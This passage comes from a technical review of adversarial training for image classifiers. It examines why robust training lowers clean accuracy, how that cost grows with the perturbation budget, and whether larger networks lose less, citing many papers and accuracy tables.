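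Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the classifier became robust without adversarial training. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This matches the theory, but a linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than a deep network trained on ImageNet, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

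### Too few training examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that clean accuracy can fall even when it doesn't conflict with robustness. They studied noiseless linear regression, where the true weights θ* predict every target perfectly, including those of perturbed inputs. Even in this setting, adding correctly labelled points to the training set can increase the error on ordinary test inputs.

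Their smallest example has three weights and one training point, (0, 0, 1), whose target determines only the third weight. Like many models with more parameters than data, the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, as measured by Euclidean length, so it sets the first two to zero. They then add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, which is the sum of the first two true weights. Many pairs of weights have that sum, and the smallest pair splits it equally.

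Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1). Before the addition the learner has (0, 0, 1), and afterwards it has (½, ½, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong by ½. The effect on test error depends on how much each feature varies in the test data. If the average squared values of the first two features are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, and the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 10) × ¼ = 2.75. In general, when the first two true weights have a positive sum, the extra point does harm exactly when

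$$\lambda_2(\theta^*_1 - 3\theta^*_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta^*_1 - \theta^*_2).$$

This example isolates the mechanism but does not imitate adversarial training, because the added point is not a slight alteration of the first one. A second example resembles adversarial training more closely. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a smooth curve through a few points on it. With only those points, it draws a nearly straight line that is close to the staircase everywhere. Adding neighbours of each point, with correct values, forces the curve to be flat on the steps where the points lie. To stay smooth, the curve then swings far from the staircase where data is sparse.

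In both examples the learner lacks the information to choose well among the functions that fit. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the extra points in the linear problem do not increase error once the training data determine every weight, or if errors in all directions count equally. They also proved that a method using unlimited unlabelled inputs prevents this increase. On CIFAR-10, they found that the clean-accuracy gap shrank as the training set grew, as would be expected if a shortage of data caused the gap.

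They also argued that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. People classify accurately and are unaffected by perturbations too small to notice, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models use fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on such features for their last few points of accuracy, and adversarial training discourages their use.

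### A more complex decision boundary

A standard classifier needs a boundary that separates the images of different classes. A robust classifier must also keep that boundary at least the perturbation budget away from every image. A straight line may separate two groups of points but pass very close to many of them, so a robust boundary has to bend around each of those points. A network too small to represent those bends cannot meet both requirements, and it may misclassify some clean images as a result.

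Nakkiran made this argument in 2019, with a problem that simple classifiers cannot solve both accurately and robustly but more complex ones can. As Morris and colleagues summarise the result, every linear classifier for that problem satisfies

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive γ. A linear classifier with almost no clean error must therefore fail under nearly every attack.

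Measurements on CIFAR-10 complicate this explanation. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020), an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of the clean training images, and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%, while a network with standard training correctly classified 93.81% of the clean test images. The adversarially trained network was therefore large enough to fit nearly all the training images along with their perturbations, and its errors came mostly from failing to generalise to new images.

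Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of clean accuracy to the training methods and tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. Adding dropout to one setting of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and PGD accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%, but most of the gap to standard training remained.

A network that does well on the training set may still lack the capacity to be robust on new images, however. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network needs at most roughly N × d weights to classify N training points robustly in d dimensions, provided the two classes are far enough apart. To be robust on new points, it may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with d. This is true even for some problems where ordinary accuracy is easy because a straight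 boundary separates the classes perfectly. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the exponent depends on k instead, and k could be far smaller than the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image.

These worst-case results prove that some data distributions are this hard, but nobody has shown that natural images are among them. The results also concern robust accuracy, so they explain a loss of clean accuracy only if a network with too little capacity trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

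Morris and colleagues studied classifiers whose decision boundary can take any shape. For two classes with smoothly varying densities, they proved that the most robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the most accurate one, or within a constant times √ε if the accurate boundary has corners. The loss of clean accuracy therefore shrinks to zero as the perturbation budget ε does. This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which requires a budget of at least 2η.

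The result is less reassuring for a fixed budget like 8/255. It limits how far the boundary moves, but a short move can still lower accuracy a lot if many images lie nearby. The version for finite datasets also needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ samples, with C between 1.5 and 3, which is a number with thousands of digits for CIFAR-sized images at 8/255. Fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee the result for a dataset of 50,000 images.

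### Perturbations that change what the image shows

A pixel budget is only a rough stand-in for human judgement. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes to MNIST digits that alter what people see. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm found a similar digit of another class and changed the original towards it, within the budget. They asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 21% of the altered digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and for 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand at 0.4, they agreed on a new label for 88% of them.

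One of the networks they tested was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the algorithm's altered digits but matched the labellers' answers on only 63%. The network was highly robust by the usual definition, partly because it ignored changes that altered the labellers' answers.

Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the original label after every permitted change, including changes like these. If real images of the other class resemble the altered ones, the network would learn to mislabel them, which could lower clean accuracy. This seems to happen rarely on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an unlimited supply of them might not include the altered shapes. Mądry and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.4 points on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, which is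 consistent with this.

In natural images, the small changes made by an attack may alter what the image appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, yet the network is still trained to label it "horse". *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a CIFAR-100 house that most observers took for a road after a change within 8/255. That observation was informal, and the paper does not report how often this happens.

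### Separated images and relabelled images

Two findings seem to conflict on whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust at the usual perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets. They excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from two of them, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet).

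| Dataset | Twice the budget (2ε) | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every case the closest pair is more than twice the budget apart. On CIFAR-10 the closest pair is 54 of the 255 brightness levels apart, and twice the budget is 16.

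Because of this separation, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset classifies all of those images correctly, even when an attacker changes them within the budget. If images with different labels are at least 2r apart, an image moved by less than r stays within r of where it started and more than r from every image with another label, so the classifier's answer does not change. For CIFAR-10, r is about 27 levels, more than three times the budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They acknowledged that measurements on samples cannot prove that the whole distribution is separated, but argued that closer pairs must be rare if none appears in the test set.

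However, the nearest-image rule is perfect on test images only because it already has their labels. A sample can also be well separated even if the distribution behind it allows no accurate and robust classifier. For example, in a sample of 50,000 points from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, again with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.08, even the closest pair will almost certainly be more than 4 apart. This is because the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest difference, and random noise makes any two points differ greatly in at least one feature. The distance is more than 25 times the 0.16 needed to pass the separation test, yet the theorem still applies. Yang and colleagues correctly object that this distribution is not itself separated, because normal variables have unlimited range, but distances within a sample would not reveal this.

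Even when images with different labels are far apart, a small change to one image can change the label people give it. The closest MNIST digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, more than twice a budget of 0.3, yet people relabelled 21 of the 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that budget. The altered digits lie in regions where the dataset has no images, so measuring distances between its images could not have revealed them.

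The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues examined those regions on CIFAR-10. Their best model, the WRN-94-16, misclassified 2,629 test images under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the people also rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 27.7% of the model's failures and 7.3% of the whole test set. The earlier estimate of roughly a tenth comes from the average person's error rate, which also includes mistakes on images that others recognised.

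For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. The nearest-image rule would give these pictures their original labels and score perfectly, so both findings can be correct. An accurate and "robust" classifier exists for the sampled images, but at 8/255 it must sometimes contradict what people see. This also weakens the argument that human vision proves accuracy and robustness are compatible, at least at this perturbation size.

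The figure of 727 could be too high or too low. The three labellers were on the research team and knew the images had been attacked, and three people are few for judging blurry 32×32-pixel pictures. They also averaged below 90% on the clean versions, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack. But nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Some of those may also have changed in appearance, as happened with the MNIST network that kept giving the original label.

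Bartoldson and colleagues measured a limit on robust accuracy, but its link to clean accuracy remains a conjecture. They suggest removing invalid images from the training attacks as well as from the benchmark. Training one network with these images and another without them would show how much the images lower clean accuracy.

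## How does the cost grow with the perturbation budget?

On CIFAR-10, each extra brightness level in the ℓ∞ training budget lowers clean accuracy by roughly one to two points, up to the standard budget of 8/255. Above that, clean accuracy falls faster. On ImageNet, each extra level lowers it by about two to four points. Very small budgets can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

### Clean accuracy at each ℓ∞ budget

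Measuring this growth requires models that differ only in the perturbation budget used in training. Tsipras and colleagues trained such a series on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained WRN-28-10 networks against PGD at five budgets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MadryLab's *robustness* software library includes pretrained ResNet-50s. The last column of the table shows another public series of ImageNet ResNet-50s, trained against a three-step attack. All figures are clean accuracy in percent.

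| ℓ∞ training budget | CIFAR-10, small ResNet (Tsipras and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 (Hou and Liu) | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (Hou and Liu) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (MadryLab) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (three-step attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20 | 95.37 | 78.38 | 76.13 | 75.80 |
| 0.5/255 | – | – | – | – | 73.73 |
| 1/255 | – | 94.67 | 74.54 | – | 72.05 |
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 93.22 | 71.43 | – | 69.10 |
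| 4/255 | 86.54 | 90.91 | 67.18 | 62.42 | 63.86 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 86.40 | 60.24 | 47.91 | 54.53 |

The loss in clean accuracy is roughly proportional to the budget, but some curves steepen as the budget grows and others flatten. In the series from Tsipras and colleagues, each of the first two levels lowers accuracy by 1.3 points and each of the last four by 1.7. On CIFAR-100, the first level lowers it by 3.8 points and each of the last four by 1.7. In the last column, each doubling of the budget multiplies the loss by about 1.8, compared with 2 if the loss were exactly proportional. One plausible reason for a steep start is that a task with many similar classes has many images close to a decision boundary, and even a small budget affects those.

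The training recipe also affects how quickly clean accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. The two ImageNet series use the same architecture and start within 0.4 points of each other, but they are 6.6 points apart at 8/255. A curve measured with one recipe is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the accuracy loss under another.

### Budgets that cost little or nothing

The public ImageNet series also includes ResNet-50s trained at nine ℓ2 budgets, some of them tiny.

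| ℓ2 training budget | Clean accuracy | Loss against standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.80% | – |
| 0.01 | 75.68% | 0.12 points |
| 0.03 | 75.76% | 0.04 points |
| 0.05 | 75.59% | 0.21 points |
| 0.1 | 74.78% | 1.02 points |
| 0.25 | 74.14% | 1.66 points |
| 0.5 | 73.16% | 2.64 points |
| 1 | 70.43% | 5.37 points |
| 3 | 62.83% | 12.97 points |
| 5 | 56.13% | 19.67 points |

At budgets up to 0.05, clean accuracy falls by at most 0.2 points, which is about the standard error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The drop reaches one point at 0.1, and from 0.25 onwards each further unit of budget lowers accuracy by another 3 to 6 points. A budget of 0.05 is very small, however. It lets an attacker change only 162 of the 150,528 values in an input image by one brightness level each.

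A wider network in the same series, a WideResNet-50-2, appears to benefit from budgets of 0.01 to 0.05, where its clean accuracy rises from 76.97% to between 77.17% and 77.26%. The other architectures do not show a consistent gain, so this may be chance. Small gains on MNIST may also be chance. Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.31% with standard training, 99.36% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 99.41% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The larger gain is ten test images out of 10,000. At larger ℓ∞ budgets, clean accuracy fell to 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3.

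Tsipras and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they trained on only a small part of MNIST. With few training images, the adversarially trained networks had higher clean accuracy than the standard one, but this advantage shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. They explain the benefit as a form of data augmentation, since the attack supplies extra training examples and a good digit classifier should ignore such small changes anyway. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes helps less with photographs. On CIFAR-10, however, Raghunathan and colleagues found a larger clean-accuracy gap with less data, so small datasets do not favour adversarial training in general.

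A small budget can make a model much more robust even when it slightly lowers clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost only 0.17 points of clean accuracy when trained at 1/255, and its accuracy under a PGD attack of that size rose from 35.29% to 52.95%. The same architecture lost 5.59 points at 1/255 on CIFAR-100, so the loss at a given budget can vary widely between datasets.

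Hou and Liu also trained a text classifier, BERT, to sort news articles by topic while an attack called TextFooler replaced words with similar ones. Here the budget is a threshold on how far a replacement may differ from the original word. With training at a threshold of 0.5, clean accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 94.2% for standard training. Accuracy under attacks at that threshold rose from 17.3% to 29.6%. At 0.9, the largest threshold, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

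### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets

The mean gap to matched architectures on CIFAR-10 is about half as large on the ℓ2 benchmark as on the ℓ∞ one, which Bunzel attributes to the weaker ℓ2 budget. A short calculation supports this. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0314\approx 1.74.$$

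The ℓ2 benchmark limits the perturbation to a length of 0.5, so the ℓ∞ attacker can move the image up to three and a half times as far.

But 1.74 is only an upper bound on the equivalent ℓ2 budget. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 can make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker can, and can also concentrate the whole change on the few pixels that matter most. A linear classifier shows how much this freedom is worth. If its score has weights w, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, written ‖w‖₁. An ℓ2 budget of r can shift it by r times the Euclidean length of the weights, ‖w‖₂. The two attackers are equally strong when

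$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

For ε = 8/255, this gives r = 1.74 if all weights have the same magnitude and r = 0.03 if only one pixel value has a nonzero weight. Weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero give an r of about 1.39.

Trained networks also fall well below the bound. MadryLab lists CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s with 95.25% clean accuracy after standard training, 92.77% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, 90.83% at 0.5 and 81.62% at 1.0. The same architecture has 87.03% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so training at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lowers clean accuracy more. Linear interpolation between neighbouring budgets suggests that an ℓ2 budget of about 0.7 lowers it as much as ℓ∞ 8/255. The small ResNets of Tsipras and colleagues, which had 88.38% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.31 and 75.75% at 1.25, give an estimate of about 1.0 for this equivalent budget.

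The public ImageNet series gives a similar proportion. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 there allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, but it lowers clean accuracy as much as an ℓ2 budget of about 2.7. In all three cases, the equivalent ℓ2 budget is 40% to 56% of the maximum length. These are rough interpolations from a few models each, but they suggest that the ℓ2 benchmark's budget of 0.5 lowers clean accuracy about as much as an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to 5/255, which fits the difference between Bunzel's two gaps.

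### Budgets above 8/255

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets. With PGD training, clean accuracy was 81.12% at 8/255, 79.38% at 10/255 and 64.93% at 16/255. Each additional 1/255 of budget therefore reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.9 points between 8/255 and 10/255, and 2.4 points between 10/255 and 16/255.

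The table compares PGD training with TRADES and with oracle-aligned adversarial training, which Addepalli and colleagues proposed. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack, whereas Square Attack uses random search. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
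| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| Oracle-aligned | 16/255 | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

With PGD, doubling the perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and raised robustness at 16/255 by 11 points. With TRADES, the network trained at 16/255 was less accurate than the one trained at half that budget, both on clean images and under every attack, including attacks of the size it was trained on.

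Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to attacks that change what the image shows, such as one at 16/255 that makes a frog look partly like a deer. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, their method alternates between two kinds of attack once the budget has grown past 12/255. The first kind must keep the image perceptually similar to the original, and the network is trained to respond to it as it would to the original. The second kind has no such restriction, and the network is trained only to match a blend of its own predictions for the clean image and for a strongly attacked version of that image.

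The result is 15 points more clean accuracy than PGD training at 16/255, with one point less robustness under Square Attack and four points less under GAMA. Addepalli and colleagues consider the larger drop under GAMA acceptable because gradient-based attacks at 16/255 often change what the image shows, whereas Square Attack mostly does not. They also found that low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which is a reason to vary the budget by image.

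Their ablation suggests that changed labels are not the main cause of the drop. Without the special treatment of changed labels, and with the budget fixed at 16/255, their method reached 71.64% clean accuracy. Raising the budget gradually during training increased this to 77.16%, and the label treatment added another 3.1 points. The gradual schedule thus recovered more than the label treatment did, while accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 fell by only one point. Much of the loss at large budgets may come from the difficulty of training against such strong attacks from the start.

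### Attack strength at a fixed budget

A weak training attack may miss the most damaging change to an image that a fixed budget allows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, measured this effect while designing AdvXL, their large-scale training method. They pretrained a vision transformer on small ImageNet images with a one-step attack, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on full-size images.

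Fine-tuning with one PGD step gave 75.0% clean accuracy and 50.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Two steps gave 73.2% and 52.3%, and three gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Going from one step to three therefore lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised robust accuracy by about two, much as a larger perturbation budget might have done. In pretraining, Wang and colleagues doubled the computation by using three steps instead of one, but clean accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.8% and robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%.

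One-step training can also fail completely without lowering clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a few epochs. One network in the paper, trained at 8/255, did well under one-step attacks at 6/255 but much worse at 2/255, because it had learned to resist only changes of particular sizes. A one-step method that seems to lose little clean accuracy at a large budget may therefore have stopped producing robust models.

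### Choosing a budget from the curve

The choice of ε depends on how much robustness a network gains for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Hou and Liu tested every network at every budget with a 20-step PGD attack. These are their results for the CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10, in percent.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.37 | 5.44 | 0.00 |
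| 1/255 | 94.67 | 78.66 | 14.12 |
| 2/255 | 93.22 | 81.91 | 28.29 |
| 4/255 | 90.91 | 81.90 | 39.79 |
| 8/255 | 86.40 | 78.13 | 45.09 |

Someone who expects attacks of at most 2/255 has no reason to train at a larger budget. Compared with training at 2/255, training at 4/255 gives the same robustness to attacks at 2/255 but 2.3 points less clean accuracy, and training at 8/255 is worse on both counts. Across their datasets, Hou and Liu found that the best model for a given attack size was usually the one trained at that size. The loss in clean accuracy from training at too large a budget can be large on ImageNet, where MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 has 14.5 points less clean accuracy than the one trained at 4/255, yet is no more robust to attacks at 4/255.

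If the size of the attack is unknown, one option is Hou and Liu's network, which takes the budget as an additional input so that the user can change it after training. Raising this input from 0 to 8/255 lowers the ResNet-18 version's clean accuracy from 93.85% to 87.44% and raises its accuracy at 8/255 from 11.68% to 45.16%, so no single setting gives the best result on both measures. Set to 8/255, the network still beats ordinary PGD training at that budget, which gave 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% accuracy at 8/255. The method worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where the WRN-28-10 version had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained only at that budget.

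The frequency of attacks matters as well as their size. Suppose that a share q of inputs arrives attacked at 8/255 and that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a larger training budget loses c points of clean accuracy and gains g points of robust accuracy, it produces fewer mistakes overall only when

$$q>\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Raising the WRN-28-10's training budget from 0 to 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 0.70 points and raises accuracy under attack by 14.12, so it reduces total errors once 5% of inputs are attacks. That threshold rises to 17% for going from 2/255 to 4/255, and to 46% for going from 4/255 to 8/255, which lowers clean accuracy by 4.51 points and raises accuracy under attack by 5.30. Below 46%, the network trained at 4/255 makes fewer mistakes than the one trained at 8/255, even though every attack is twice the size it trained on. If a successful attack does ten times as much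 harm as an ordinary mistake, the 46% threshold drops to about 8%.

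## Do larger models lose less clean accuracy?

Larger networks usually lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training. In three sets of experiments that compared adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same size, the clean-accuracy gap shrank by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, however, most of the benefit comes from enlarging small networks. Beyond about the size of a WRN-34-10, more parameters add little clean accuracy unless there are also more training images.

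Standard networks also become more accurate with size, so a larger adversarially trained network can have higher clean accuracy than a smaller one and still lose just as much to adversarial training. If enlarging a network adds three points of clean accuracy under both standard and adversarial training, the gap between the two stays the same. Showing that larger networks lose less therefore requires comparing the clean accuracy of standard and adversarially trained networks at both sizes.

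### Networks too small to fit the attacked images

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, starting with two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 hidden units, and doubling these numbers at each step. Small networks learned to recognise digits with standard training, but with PGD training at a budget of 0.3 they gave every image the same label, which is right about 10% of the time.

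The training objective explains this collapse. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, ignoring it is the better solution. The collapse ends abruptly as the networks grow, with robust accuracy jumping from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, according to Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the published plot in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021).

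The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with the 7.9-point gap was a ResNet widened by a factor of ten. The original ResNet had a gap of 13.3 points, with 92.7% clean accuracy after standard training and 79.4% after PGD training. Widening it raised accuracy against PGD attacks by only 2.1 points.

The training losses suggest why the narrow network lost more. With standard training, both networks fitted the clean training images almost perfectly. After PGD training, the narrow network had an average loss of 1.11 on attacked training images, which corresponds to a typical probability of 33% on the correct label. The wide network's loss was 0.02, which corresponds to 98%. The narrow network was therefore large enough to fit the clean images but not the attacked ones, as the complex-boundary explanation predicts. The wide network, like the one Yang and colleagues studied, lost clean accuracy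 even though it fitted the attacked images.

### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues found that larger adversarially trained Inception networks were more robust to one-step attacks, up to twice the normal size, which was the largest they could train. Xie and Yuille (2019) scaled much further in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, training ResNets with 152 to 638 layers against a 30-step targeted PGD attack at 16/255 and keeping the rest of the training setup fixed.

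| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Clean accuracy under adversarial training was still rising at 638 layers, the deepest network, for which the paper reports 67.2% in its results table but 68.7% in its text. Standard training gained far less from depth. Its accuracy rose only from 78.9% with a ResNet-152 to 79.4% with a ResNet-338, and levelled off after about 200 layers. The gap between standard and adversarial training therefore fell from 16.8 points at 152 layers to 14.0 at 338. If standard accuracy stayed at about 79.4%, the gap at 638 layers was roughly 12 points, using the table's figure.

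Greater depth also raised clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-518 reached 66.7% clean accuracy and 46.2% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. When they weakened the training attack from 30 steps to five, the ResNet-152 reached a similar clean accuracy of 66.9%, but its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack fell to 37.8%.

### Modern architectures and matched references

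Singh and colleagues adversarially trained ConvNeXts and vision transformers (ViTs) of several sizes at ImageNet's usual perturbation budget of 4/255. They started each run from a network with standard training on the same images, so each robust network can be compared with a standard one that has the same architecture and data. The networks in the next table received 50 epochs of adversarial training and have a convolutional stem, which replaces the usual step of cutting the image into patches with a few convolutions.

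| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 million | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 million | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 million | 75.3% | 54.4% |
| ViT-S | 22.8 million | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| ViT-M | 39.5 million | 72.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B | 87.1 million | 74.4% | 52.6% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise with every increase in size. The next table compares the gaps, averaged separately over Singh and colleagues' three small networks (ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and a ConvNeXt variant with 23 million parameters) and their four medium and large ones. It also includes the two earlier comparisons with standard references. Arrows run from the smaller networks to the larger ones.

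| Experiment | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ten times wider | 92.7% → 95.2% | 79.4% → 87.3% | 13.3 → 7.9 |
| Xie and Yuille, ImageNet, 152 → 338 layers | 78.9% → 79.4% | 62.1% → 65.4% | 16.8 → 14.0 |
| Singh and colleagues, ImageNet, small → medium and large | 79.8% → 81.9% | 69.5% → 74.1% | 10.3 → 7.8 |

An adversarially trained network makes more errors than a standard one, so its accuracy would rise by more points even if increasing size removed the same share of errors from both. This explains most of the narrowing of the accuracy gap in Mądry's experiment, where widening the network removed 34% of clean errors with standard training and 38% with adversarial training. It explains less of the narrowing on ImageNet, where extra depth removed 2% of errors with standard training and 9% with adversarial training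 in Xie and Yuille's networks. The corresponding figures for Singh and colleagues are 10% and 15%.

Short training does not explain why Singh and colleagues' small networks had a larger gap than the ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, though it may also have limited the small networks' accuracy. The small networks had a mean gap of 8.0 points after 300 epochs. The ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B averaged 76.1% clean accuracy after 250 epochs, a gap of about six points.

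### Width at equal robustness

Some training methods need different settings for different network sizes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied this by training WRN-34 networks with width multipliers of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10. They used TRADES, which minimises the loss on clean images plus λ times a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, in percent.

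| λ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26 / 47.81 | 84.44 / 54.45 | 84.90 / 54.18 |
| 9 | 73.78 / 48.01 | 82.77 / 55.34 | 84.13 / 55.29 |
| 12 | 72.29 / 47.87 | 81.59 / 55.61 | 83.59 / 55.98 |
| 18 | 70.13 / 47.02 | 79.97 / 55.43 | 82.21 / 56.43 |

At λ = 6, the value in the original TRADES paper, doubling the width from 5 to 10 raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.3. This is because wider networks were right more often, but attacks also changed their predictions more often. Wu and colleagues found that, at λ = 6, the share of images whose predicted label, correct or not, stayed the same under attack fell from 69.3% at width 1 to 68.3% at width 5 and 67.3% at width 10.

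They also proved that the loss gradient with respect to the image grows no faster than the square root of the network's width. This upper bound does not prove that wide networks must be less stable, but they did measure larger gradients in wider networks.

At λ = 9, the networks of widths 5 and 10 both have about 55.3% robust accuracy, but the wider one is 1.4 points more accurate on clean images. Increasing λ from 6 to 18 makes the widest network 2.3 points more robust but lowers its clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Researchers can therefore tune λ to put much of the benefit of extra width into either clean or robust accuracy.

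Widening the network from 1 to 5 adds far more clean accuracy, over eight points at every λ. Wu and colleagues' comparison includes no networks with standard training, but the gap between standard and adversarial training almost certainly shrank. From width 1 to width 10, clean accuracy rose by 8.6 points at λ = 6, whereas Mądry's tenfold widening added only 2.5 points with standard training.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that deep, narrow networks are more robust than wide, shallow ones that need the same amount of computation.

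### Size and data on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

RobustBench lists several methods that were used to train models of two sizes on the same data. The main example is *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which includes networks trained with and without extra real images. Four other papers also have a pair in which the larger model is a WRN-70-16: *LAS-AT* (2022), *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

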